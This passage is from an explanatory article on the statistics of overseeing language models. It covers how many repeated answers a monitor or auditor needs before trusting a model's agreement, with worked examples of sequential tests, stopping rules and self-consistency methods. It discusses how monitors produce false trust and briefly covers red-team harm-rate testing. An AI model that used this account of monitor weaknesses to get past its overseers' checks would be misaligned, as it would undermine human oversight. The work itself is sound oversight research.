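# How many samples an overseer needs before trusting a model's uncertainty

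## What repeated answers can tell an overseer

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software that runs it draws one at random using those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. People who depend on the model have a simple way to judge how sure it is, which is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. What this count can establish depends on how many answers there are and on which of several meanings of "sure" is intended.

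Suppose a company wants to know how much notice it must give to end a supply contract. It sends a model the contract and the question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Nine answers are "30 days" and one is "60 days". What can the company conclude?

If a model gives "30 days" as a contract's notice period in nine of ten answers, an overseer can't safely conclude that the model is 90% sure, or that "30 days" has a 90% chance of being right. Ten answers are a small sample. A model that gives "30 days" only 70% of the time would still give it at least nine times out of ten in about 15% of such trials. The matching answers could also share a mistake. Suppose an amendment on the contract's last page raises the notice period to 60 days, and the model usually overlooks it. Then all nine answers are wrong for the same reason, and ninety more would mostly repeat the mistake.

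### What the answers are a sample of

An *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to rely on a model's output. An overseer with *black-box access* can send prompts and read outputs, but cannot see token probabilities or the model's internal state. By repeating a prompt under the same settings, such an overseer can estimate the model's *answer distribution*, which is the probability of each distinct answer to that prompt under those settings.

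Suppose that for the contract question these probabilities are 80% for "30 days", 15% for "60 days" and 5% for "90 days". The *leading answer* is the one with the highest probability, here "30 days". It doesn't have to be correct or have a majority. The *margin* is the leading answer's probability minus the runner-up's, here 65 percentage points. The *agreement rate* is the probability that a new sample matches an answer the overseer chose beforehand. If that answer came from a draft letter in which the company's lawyer had written "60 days", the agreement rate would be 15%.

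It matters that the overseer chooses the answer beforehand, because the most frequent answer in a sample of ten may owe part of its lead to luck. If a model were equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one would still make up 62% of a sample of ten on average.

The overseer also has to group answers by meaning before counting them, because "30 days", "thirty days" and "one must give 30 days' notice" are different strings that give the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much answers vary in meaning, uses the same grouping.

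The distribution of a model's answers depends on the prompt and the settings, and some of those settings are easy to miss. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets customers choose how much effort a model puts into a response. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is "high" on Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so an overseer who switches between them without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort level. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, some only part of the time. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes an "adaptive" mode in which Claude skips this step on requests it judges simple. If an overseer samples ten answers to a question of borderline difficulty, Claude could reason before some of them and not others.

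### Why the overseer often has only the answers

An overseer may not need repeated samples if the interface reports token probabilities. If the model's whole answer were the single token "30", one request could show that the token had a probability of 80%. These interfaces report the natural logarithm of the probability, the *log probability*, which for 80% is about −0.22. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's two main interfaces, describes an option called `logprobs` that returns this number for each output token. But support varies by model, and most newer models that reason before answering don't offer it.

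OpenAI's models have a setting for reasoning effort, and on some of them its lowest value is "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the options for temperature (how random the draw is) and log-probabilities from any request with a setting above "none". An overseer can therefore get token probabilities by switching reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer "none". However, a model without reasoning has a different answer distribution from the model that most users will meet.

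The restriction is older than GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that requests to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2 that include these options return an error at any effort above "none", and that the original GPT-5 models reject them altogether. Even where the options were documented as supported, they did not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the token drawn, but gave a server error when a request asked for two or more candidate tokens at each position. In a later test in the thread, GPT-5.4 worked with twenty candidates but GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These are informal checks by a handful of developers, but they are a reason to try the option on the exact model before building a monitor around it.

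Anthropic appears to offer no token probabilities. Its *Create a Message*, the reference for requests from its command-line tool, lists no parameter for log probabilities or temperature, and the example response contains neither. Anthropic's guidance also says customers should omit temperature on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Setting it on Claude Haiku 5.5 can cause an error, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and the *migration guide* for Claude Sonnet 5 warns of an error for any value but the default. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

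| Models | Temperature setting | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No option listed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | No option listed |
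| Claude Sonnet 5 | Default value only | No option listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No option listed |

*Documentation as of November 2026.*

How much has the overseer lost? For models that reason first, probably less than it seems. The probability of the token "30" at the end of a response is conditional on the reasoning that came before it. Suppose that in 80% of runs the model's reasoning misses the amendment, after which it writes "30" with probability 99%, and that in the other 20% it finds the amendment and writes "60" with probability 99%. Either way, the log probabilities from a single run would show an answer at 99%. The figure the overseer wants averages over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

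P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

For "30 days" this comes to 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.01, or about 79%. No single response contains that number. The direct way to estimate it is to run the model repeatedly, with new reasoning each time, and even an overseer with full access to token probabilities would have to do much the same.

### What a fixed temperature does

Temperature rescales the token probabilities before the model draws a token. A token with probability p at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Three tokens at 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. OpenAI's range is 0 to 2, and an older Anthropic reference gives 0 to 1, both with a default of 1.

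As the temperature falls towards 0, the most probable token wins nearly every draw. A model that assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two one-token answers at temperature 1 would then typically give the same one ten times out of ten, and the overseer would learn almost nothing from the last nine. High agreement at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence about how the model divides its probability at temperature 1. Anthropic warned in that reference that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0, and OpenAI does not guarantee determinism even when a request fixes the random seed.

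With longer answers, temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose an early token in the model's reasoning on the contract question determines which part of the contract it consults. It turns to the amendments with probability 40% and then always answers "60 days". It turns to the main text with probability 60%, and a second token then decides between "30 days" (55%) and "90 days" (45%). At temperature 1, "60 days" is the most likely answer at 40%, ahead of "30 days" at 33%. At temperature 0.5, the likelier option at each of the two tokens gains probability, and "30 days" leads "60 days" by 41% to 31%. Near temperature 0, the model always answers "30 days", and the correct answer, "60 days", no longer appears in the sample.

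An overseer should therefore sample at the temperature at which people will use the model. If a model no longer accepts the setting, the overseer and the users all get whatever the provider applies, but the overseer cannot vary the temperature to see how far the agreement depends on it. It is worse when the setting appears to work but does nothing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. Someone comparing agreement at "temperature 0.2" and "temperature 1" through OpenRouter would be sampling from the same distribution both times, and might well mistake the similar results for evidence that the model's answers are stable.

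### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model is sure of this answer" can mean at least three things, and an overseer who confuses them will try to learn something that the samples cannot show.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a settled answer | One answer leads every rival, by at least whatever margin the overseer sets | Samples only |
| Its answers vary little | The agreement rate with the leading answer is high, say 90% or more | Samples only |
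| Its confidence matches its accuracy (*calibration*) | Across many questions, the answers in which it has 90% confidence are right 90% of the time | Samples and correct labels |

A label here is the correct answer from some source other than the model, such as a lawyer who has read the whole contract.

A model can have a settled answer and still vary a lot between samples. If it gave "30 days" 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over four other answers, "30 days" would lead by 25 points, but the model would give a different answer in most samples. Low variation, however, does imply a settled answer. If one answer has 90% of the probability, no rival can have more than 10%, so it must lead by at least 80 points.

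The company's nine matching answers are fairly good evidence that the model has a settled answer, at least between the two that turned up. If "30 days" and "60 days" were equally likely, a split of nine to one or more lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. But the matches are poor evidence that the agreement rate is as high as 90%, because a rate of 80% would produce nine or more matches in 38% of trials. They also can't show whether "30 days" is right unless the overseer knows something about how often answers like this one are correct.

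More samples would fix the second of these weaknesses but not the lack of evidence about correctness. For example, a model might overlook amendments so reliably that it gives the same distribution of answers for a contract with an amendment as for one without, even though its most common answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. Even with a million answers about each contract, no rule that uses only the samples could tell the two cases apart, so somebody has to read the contracts.

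One label can't show whether the model is calibrated either. Once the lawyer has read the contract, we know whether "30 days" is right, but not whether 90% was the proper degree of confidence. An auditor needs many questions to check that. If the auditor gathers 200 questions on which the model's agreement rate is about 90%, and the leading answer is right on about 180 of them, then agreement is a good guide to accuracy on questions of that sort. If it is right on only 120, the model is overconfident, however stable its answers. A model can also be calibrated without being stable. If its leading answers hold only 40% of the probability and are right 40% of the time, it is well calibrated but not very useful.

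If an overseer asks the model how sure it is, the model samples its reply just as it samples its answers, so it might write "I am 95% confident" on one run and "80%" on the next. Stated confidence therefore has its own distribution, which the overseer can estimate by repeating the question. Checking whether stated confidence matches the model's accuracy still requires labels showing which answers are correct. Asking for a figure also changes the prompt, which may change the answers.

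### Auditors, monitors and two ways of being wrong

An overseer's job determines how much of this evidence they can gather. An *auditor* works offline on many questions, with correct labels for some of them, and can usually afford many samples. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a 2,000-token response costs 8 cents, and twenty responses to each of 500 questions cost about $800, plus input tokens. With labels for a few hundred of those questions, the auditor can examine all three claims.

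A *runtime monitor* handles one live query while the user waits, with no label to check the answer against. It can draw perhaps three or five samples, or ten if a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and then it must pass the answer on, withhold it or escalate it to a person. It can use those samples to judge whether the model has a settled answer and whether the answers vary much. It must rely on an auditor's results for calibration, and these help only to the extent that the live query resembles the audited questions.

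Spending more can get a monitor its answers sooner. OpenAI's interface has a parameter for requesting up to 128 answers at once, on models that support it, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. Requesting ten answers at once therefore means paying for all ten, even if the monitor might have stopped after three. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price.

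Both kinds of overseer can make two kinds of error. *False trust* is accepting a reliability claim that is untrue, and *false alarm* is rejecting or escalating an output that deserved trust. The overseer chooses in advance what probability of false trust to permit. This probability is the *error level*, often 5% or 1%.

Suppose the company wants to accept "30 days" only if the model's agreement rate with it is at least 80%, and its rule is to accept when at least nine of ten answers match. If the true rate is 70%, the rule produces false trust about 15% of the time. If the true rate is just under 80%, it does so nearly 38% of the time, far above a 5% error level. Requiring all ten answers to match would lower this worst case to about 11%. But a model with a true rate of 95%, which clearly meets the standard, would then fail about 40% of the time, compared with about 9% under the looser rule.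 With only ten samples, changing the rule to reduce one error increases the other, so the company needs more samples to reduce both.

The error level applies only to the claim the overseer tested. A company that correctly accepts "the agreement rate is at least 80%" has made no statistical error, even if the contract says 60 days.

These figures also assume that the company fixed the number of samples at ten in advance. A monitor will often prefer a *stopping rule*, which uses the data so far to decide after each sample whether to stop. This saves samples on easy queries, but it changes the error probabilities. For example, suppose a model's agreement rate is 70%, below the 80% standard. A monitor that draws three answers and trusts the model if all three match will trust it 34% of the time. A monitor that draws up to ten answers and trusts the model as soon as there are three matches in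 a row will trust it 86% of the time.

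## Testing whether the answers agree often enough

The monitor that waited for three matches in a row gave a substandard model too many chances to pass. An overseer can avoid this by fixing the number of samples before drawing any, or by using a stopping rule whose boundaries account for the repeated checks. A fixed sample size is easier to understand, and it provides a baseline for judging how many samples the stopping rules need.

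Both approaches count matches with a reference answer fixed beforehand. If the company has no such answer, it can take the model's first answer as the reference and start counting at the second. Both also assume that the samples are independent and that the agreement rate is constant across samples.

### Fixing the number of samples in advance

The strictest rule is to draw n answers and trust the model only if every one matches the reference. If the agreement rate is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Now suppose the company wants to rule out a disagreement rate of d or higher. The hardest case to catch is a model that disagrees exactly d of the time, which passes with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below the error level α, the company needs

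n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − d)

With α and d both at 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the company needs 59 straight matches. To rule out a disagreement rate of 1%, it needs 299. At 8 cents a response, the price worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, testing a single question costs about $5 with 59 responses and $24 with 299.

People usually express this result as "95% confidence" that the model disagrees less than 5% of the time. It means that a model with a disagreement rate of 5% or more would produce 59 straight matches less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how common models below the limit are.

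When the disagreement rate d is small, the number of consecutive matches needed to rule it out is roughly 3/d, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − d) is close to −d. Conversely, n consecutive matches rule out disagreement rates above roughly 3/n. For ten matches, this gives 30% (the exact figure is 26%).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. A test needs 299 prompts without a harmful reply to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur warns that these numbers assume roughly independent trials, and that prompts written from the same template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

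The no-disagreement rule is good at preventing false trust, but it produces many false alarms. A model that disagrees 1% of the time is well within a 5% limit, yet it would fail to match 59 times in a row about 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need an agreement rate of about 99.9%. The company could allow one disagreement, but it would then need 93 samples to rule out the same 5% disagreement rate.

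To control both errors, the overseer has to choose two agreement rates: a low rate p₀, at which trusting the model would be a mistake, and a high rate p₁, at which not trusting it would be a mistake. Suppose the company sets p₀ at 80% and p₁ at 95%, and allows a 5% chance of each error.

The number of matches in n samples has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), and for large n its distribution is close to normal. The company needs a pass mark far enough above the mean for p₀ and far enough below the mean for p₁. Writing z for the number of standard deviations that leaves the permitted error in one tail (1.645 for 5%), the two conditions meet when

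n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here α is the permitted probability of false trust and β is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For the company's choices, the formula gives [1.645 × (0.400 + 0.218) / 0.15]² = 45.9, which rounds up to 46 samples.

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of samples needed. With 46 samples and at most four disagreements allowed, the exact binomial probabilities are 3.3% for false trust and 7.9% for false alarms. The smallest fixed test that keeps both below 5% uses 50 samples and allows five disagreements.

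The gap between the two rates affects the number of samples needed far more than the error levels do, because the formula squares the gap. Telling 80% from 85% with the same error levels would take about 621 samples. Comparing two versions of a model takes more samples than comparing one model with a fixed standard, because the overseer must estimate both rates. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for detecting when an AI system has got worse, gives a formula for this comparison. By that formula, the overseer would need about 100 samples from each version to detect a fall from 95% to 80%.

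### Why checking after every sample inflates false trust

Fifty samples will often seem wasteful. If the first fourteen answers all match, they already meet the no-disagreement rule for an 80% agreement rate, since 0.80¹⁴ is 4.4%, so an overseer might ask why they shouldn't stop there.

The company could trust the model after 14 straight matches if it had planned from the start to look at only 14 samples. Suppose instead that it keeps sampling after a failed test, checking after every sample whether the matches so far are significant at the 5% level in a test of 80% agreement. It would stop and trust the model after 14 straight matches, or after 21 out of 22, 28 out of 30, 34 out of 37, 40 out of 44 or 45 out of 50. Each of these tests would be valid by itself, but a model that agrees exactly 80% of the time has an 11.8% chance of passing at least one of them, more than twice the permitted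 error.

Medical researchers had already met this problem in clinical trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would wrongly find a difference between two equally effective treatments if they tested the accumulating data at regular intervals and stopped at the first result significant at 5%. He also gave the stricter significance level that each test must use to keep the overall rate of false findings at 5%.

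| Number of checks | False findings if each check uses 5% | Level per check that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |

With unlimited checks, a false finding is certain eventually. Pocock's figures are for two-sided tests on normally distributed measurements, so they won't apply exactly to an agreement test, but he found broadly similar results for other kinds of data.

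Repeated testing is more likely to produce a false finding when samples are small, because each new observation can change the result a lot. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated a million data sets with no real effect, ran a 5% test on six observations and repeated it after adding each new one. The share of data sets with at least one false finding passed 10% by the tenth observation and 15% by the sixteenth. A careful monitor might draw about that many samples.

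The same concern applies to less formal rules. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes sampling until the estimated failure rate settles, which took roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt in its experiments. This is a sensible way to save money, but the estimate's error level is unknown until someone calculates it. The estimate can also settle too early. Twenty samples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and fifty are compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

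An overseer who knows in advance how many checks they will make can use a stricter significance level, such as Pocock's. If they want to check after every sample, with no planned end, a test designed for this is better.

### Wald's sequential test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. It uses the same two rates as the fixed test, which in the company's case are 80% ("don't trust") and 95% ("trust"). After each sample, the overseer calculates how many times more probable the answers so far would be at 95% than at 80%, and stops sampling when this ratio is large or small enough.

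A match multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. A disagreement multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios, so the overseer keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- a match adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.172;
- a disagreement subtracts ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386.

Wald's upper boundary for the score is ln((1 − β)/α), and the lower boundary is ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, these are +2.944 and −2.944, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 to 1 in either direction. The overseer trusts the model if the score reaches the upper boundary, withholds trust if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise draws another sample.

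A single disagreement cancels about eight matches, so the company could run this test without logarithms. It would add one point for a match, subtract eight for a disagreement, trust the model at 18 points and reject it at −17 or below. The decisions are the same as with logarithms unless a run reaches thirteen disagreements, which is very rare.

A run without any disagreement therefore stops at 18 samples, a run with one at 27, and a run with two at 36. Rejection can come much sooner, since three disagreements within the first ten samples are enough. The company's original result of nine matches and one disagreement scores one point, so under this test the company would continue sampling.

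A perfect run needs 18 matches under Wald's test, compared with 14 under the no-disagreement rule. A model fails the no-disagreement rule after one disagreement but can still pass Wald's test, and the higher threshold offsets those extra chances to pass.

The error guarantee has a short proof. Every run that ends in trust is at least 19 times as probable at 95% agreement as at 80%, so the total probability of trust, summed over all such runs, is also at least 19 times as high at 95%. The total at 95% can't exceed 1, so the total at 80% can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument in reverse limits the probability of a false alarm to 5.3%.

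This is slightly above the 5% the company asked for, which is why textbooks describe the error levels as approximate. The score usually overshoots a boundary slightly, so the actual error rates are usually lower than the bound. An exact calculation for this example gives 4.5% false trust at 80% agreement and 3.2% false alarms at 95%. An overseer who wants a strict 5% limit on false trust can raise the upper boundary to a ratio of 20. This changes almost nothing here, and a perfect run still stops at 18. The running ratio is also the simplest example of an *e-process*, an evidence score that is unlikely ever to grow large if the claim being tested against is true.

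### How many samples the sequential test needs

The length of a run now depends on luck, so the overseer can only calculate an average. On average, the score at the end of a run equals the number of samples multiplied by the average change per sample. Rearranging this gives Wald's approximation:

average samples ≈ [P(trust) × upper boundary + P(reject) × lower boundary] / average change per sample

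At 95% agreement, the score changes by an average of 0.95 × 0.172 − 0.05 × 1.386 = 0.094 per sample. The expected final score is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65, so the test takes an average of about 2.65 / 0.094 ≈ 28 samples. At 80% agreement, the average change is −0.140 and the expected final score is −2.65, which gives about 19 samples.

These figures are a bit low because the formula assumes that each run ends exactly on a boundary, whereas a disagreement moves the score so far that it usually lands well past the lower boundary. The exact averages are 30.6 samples at 95% and 22.6 at 80%. Compared with the 50-sample fixed test, the company saves about 39% of the samples if the model is good and 55% if it isn't.

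A company can get part of this saving without Wald's test. If it runs the 50-sample test, it can stop at the sixth disagreement, because the model can no longer pass. At 80% agreement, that takes about 30 samples on average. A good model takes much longer to test, because it needs 45 matches to pass.

In *Optimum character of the sequential probability ratio test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error probabilities at least as low as those of Wald's test has a smaller average sample size at either of the two rates the overseer named. According to *Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the saving over a test with a fixed sample size and the same error probabilities is 50% or more in many cases. The theorem is about averages, so a particular run may still be long, and it doesn't apply at rates other than those two.

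Wald's test can save more trials when the true rate is more extreme than either of the two rates being compared. Bhardwaj applied it to AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and reports 78% fewer trials, well above what the theory predicts when the true rate equals one of those two. One worked example tests a pass rate of 90% against 80%, allowing a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. For an agent that passes 80% of the time, the paper gives an average of 34 trials, but its own formula gives about 54. A test with a fixed number of trials would take about 102, so the saving is close to half. With the same settings, an agent that never failed would pass after only 20 trials, a saving of 80%. The reported 78% is therefore plausible for agents that nearly always pass, but an overseer shouldn't expect it in borderline cases.

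### Rates in the middle and a cap on samples

If the true agreement rate is 89%, the effects of matches and disagreements on the score nearly cancel out, so chance largely determines which boundary the score reaches. The test takes about 44 samples on average and ends in trust about 52% of the time. Nearly a third of runs are still undecided after 46 samples, and about one in fifteen would need more than 100.

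Whether rejecting such a model is an error depends on what the company meant by its two rates. If it wants to trust every model with agreement above 80%, the test wrongly rejects this one almost half the time, and neither 5% limit covers that mistake. The company should choose the two rates so that either decision is acceptable for any model whose agreement rate falls between them. If it can't accept both, it needs to move the rates closer together, which requires many more samples.

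In this example the average at 89% remains below the 50 samples of the fixed test, but in other cases the average can exceed the fixed sample size for some rates in the middle, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The statistician Gary Lorden designed a variant to limit this average. It uses a third rate between the other two and runs two one-sided tests at once, each comparing the middle rate with one of the outer ones. The first test to finish rules out its outer rate, which settles the question. With a well-chosen middle rate and small permitted errors, this comes close to minimising the largest average number of samples across all possible rates.

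Most overseers will also want a hard cap on the number of samples, if only because users won't wait for a hundred answers. The cap's effect on the guarantee depends on how the overseer treats runs that reach it without a decision. The table gives exact figures for the company's test.

| Cap | If still undecided | False trust at 80% agreement | False alarm at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep sampling | 4.5% | 3.2% |
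| 46 samples | Don't trust | 3.9% | 14.7% |
| 46 samples | Trust | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| 28 samples | Don't trust | 2.9% | 36.6% |
| 28 samples | Trust | 27.4% | 2.5% |

If the overseer withholds trust from models that are still undecided at the cap, the limit on false trust still holds, because the cap only removes some of the ways to reach the upper boundary. However, false alarms increase. If the overseer trusts undecided models instead, the limit on false trust is no longer guaranteed. A compromise is to trust an undecided model at 46 samples only if it has had at most four disagreements. This gives 5.2% false trust and 7.6% false alarms, which narrowly misses both targets.

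A more honest option is to report that the test was inconclusive. Bhardwaj's framework, which uses a fixed number of samples, passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate lies above the required level, and fails it only if the whole interval lies below. If the required rate is 85%, 45 passes out of 50 are inconclusive, as are 90 out of 100, but 180 out of 200 are enough to pass. After an inconclusive result, an auditor can draw more samples, while a monitor would probably escalate the query to a person.

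A monitor limited to ten samples can reject a model in the 80% against 95% test but never trust one, since trust takes at least 18 samples. It needs an easier test. If it lowers p₀ to 50% and keeps p₁ at 95%, five straight matches are enough for trust, and so are nine out of ten if the disagreement is among the first five. The company could then act on its original ten answers if they came in such an order. But it would have ruled out only an agreement rate of 50% or less, which is much weaker than ruling out 80%, as it wanted.

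### Applying the test to language models: ConSol

*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's test to reduce the number of answers needed for *self-consistency*, a method that samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one. Researchers often draw 40 or 64 answers per question, but ConSol stops earlier if it seems clear which answer will be the most common.

At each step, the method takes the two most common answers so far, ignores the rest, and tests whether the leader is more likely than the runner-up. It doesn't check the answers against a reference answer. The test compares the hypothesis that the leader's share of the pair is 50% with the hypothesis that it is 50.01%. The experiments used OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and GPT-4o-mini, on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and school mathematics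 (GSM8K). The baseline was 40 answers to each question.

| Questions and model | Accuracy with 40 answers | Accuracy with ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, o3-mini low | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME24, o3-mini medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME24, o3-mini high | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini low | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

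These are large savings for little or no loss of accuracy. AIME24 has 30 questions, so the rise from 70% to 80% is only three more correct answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain came from harder questions, on which ConSol could draw up to 256 answers.

But ConSol's settings don't keep its error level at 5%, although Lee and colleagues present this as its advantage over earlier methods. To avoid long runs, they allowed a β of 94.9976%, meaning that the test could miss a real leader almost 95% of the time. In Wald's formula, this lowers the upper boundary from a ratio of 19 to (1 − 0.949976)/0.05, or 1.0005. Each answer for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.0002, so the test stops as soon as the leader is three answers ahead. With this boundary, the proof given earlier shows only that the error is at most 1/1.0005, or 99.95%.

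The error can be that large. If a model gave two answers with equal probability, one would eventually get three ahead by chance, after nine samples on average, and ConSol would declare it dominant. The lower boundary doesn't prevent this, because the test always measures the lead of whichever answer is currently ahead. Even if the overseer had chosen which answer to test before sampling, ConSol would falsely declare it dominant 25% of the time.

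A lead of three is still a reasonable rule of thumb when the model strongly favours one answer. If a model splits 80:20 between two answers, the less likely one reaches a lead of three first only 1.5% of the time. With a 60:40 split, this rises to 23%. Lee and colleagues observed that most questions in their data had a clear favourite, which is probably why ConSol did well on these benchmarks.

One of their examples shows how weak the evidence can be on the other questions. It uses a variant of the method that averages over many possible leads. The variant stopped after sampling 63 answers to a geometry problem, with nine votes for one answer and six for each of three others. The leading answer was correct, but it had only about a seventh of the votes.

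Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the settings and that they tested only short-answer and multiple-choice questions. For an overseer, ConSol is most useful for finding what is probably the model's most likely answer with few samples. An overseer who needs a limit on false trust is better served by later methods. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two with error guarantees that hold whenever sampling stops. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and the other certifies that it is the single most likely answer.

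### Choosing which model to ask next

So far the overseer has put every question to the same model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, considered an overseer who has several models and decides after each answer which one to ask next. They assumed the question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. The score works as in Wald's test, except that it compares the possibility that one answer is correct with the possibility that the other is, and how far each response moves the score depends on which model gave it. The overseer stops sampling when the probability of error, given the evidence and the overseer's starting beliefs, is low enough.

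Suppose the company wants to know whether "30 days" is correct, and asks models to approve or reject it. A lenient model approves 95% of correct figures but also 40% of wrong ones. A strict model approves only 60% of correct figures and 5% of wrong ones. Approval from the strict model is strong evidence, because it is 12 times as likely for a correct figure as for a wrong one. Approval from the lenient model is only about 2.4 times as likely. Rejection is stronger evidence when it comes from the lenient model, because it is 12 times as likely for a wrong figure as for a correct one, compared with about 2.4 times for the strict model.

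Li and colleagues therefore propose that, for each possible truth, the overseer pick the model that supplies the most evidence for it relative to price and waiting time. While the score favours "correct", the overseer queries the model picked for "correct" (here the strict model, if prices and speeds are equal). When the score favours "wrong", the overseer switches to the other model. If the figure is correct, the overseer needs about 40% fewer queries with the strict model than with the lenient one to gather the same evidence.

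Li and colleagues proved that this two-model policy comes close to the lowest possible cost as the permitted error approaches zero, however many models are available. The optimal policy can be far more complicated and sometimes uses every model. In their example with two mirror-image specialists, the best single model costs three times as much as the pair when the cost of waiting rises in proportion to time, and thirteen times as much when it rises with the square of time.

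They also compared their policy with a fixed plan that sets the number of queries to each model in advance. The best fixed plan costs four times as much, but only in the limit where each answer carries very little information and the permitted error then shrinks towards zero. At a 5% error level, a similar calculation gives a factor of about two, closer to the saving in the company's example.

To test the policy, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy, price and speed of 18 models on 1,084 labelled tasks, in which a model judges whether a solution to a university mathematics problem is correct. In simulations, when the required confidence was high, the two-model policy cost only a few per cent more than a near-optimal baseline using all 18. These simulations assumed that waiting costs were proportional to time; the gap was generally larger when waiting costs rose faster.

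The assumptions are much stronger than those of an agreement test. The overseer must already know how often each model approves correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, which takes labelled questions of the same kind. The policy also treats every answer as independent evidence, even when the same model has already answered the question. If that model keeps overlooking the contract's amendment, its tenth approval adds almost no evidence beyond its first, yet raises the score by the same amount. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they generated each answer at random from the model's average accuracy instead of asking the models the same question repeatedly.

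## Certifying which answer the model favours

Wald's test needs two agreement rates, one too low to trust and one high enough to trust, and for many questions an overseer has no good reason to choose one pair over another. Suppose the company asks the model what it would cost to end the supply contract early. The contract contains a formula that is easy to misread, so the model could answer with almost any sum. In repeated runs, it gives "$12,000" with probability 36% and four other sums with probability 16% each. The model would fail any test for 80% agreement, but "$12,000" is still 20 percentage points more likely than any other answer. The company may want to confirm this before it pays a lawyer to check the figure.

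The company doesn't know these probabilities, or how many different sums the model might produce. It can still try to show that an answer has a *majority*, meaning a probability above one half, or that it is the *mode*, meaning the model's most probable answer. Here "$12,000" is the mode but doesn't have a majority. A majority is easier to test for, because the overseer can count every other answer as a mismatch without needing a list of possible answers.

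### How many votes are enough

One approach is self-consistency with a fixed number of samples. Researchers also call this majority voting, although the winner needs only a plurality. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives an upper bound on the probability that the winner isn't the mode, the model's most probable answer.

Their argument compares the mode with one rival at a time. Give each sample a score of +1 if it matches the mode, −1 if it matches the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the two probabilities, which is at least the margin δ. The rival can draw level or win only if the scores add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, puts the probability of that at no more than e^(−nδ²/2). With k possible answers the mode has k − 1 rivals,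 so the chance of a wrong winner is at most k − 1 times this. To keep it at or below the error level α, the overseer needs

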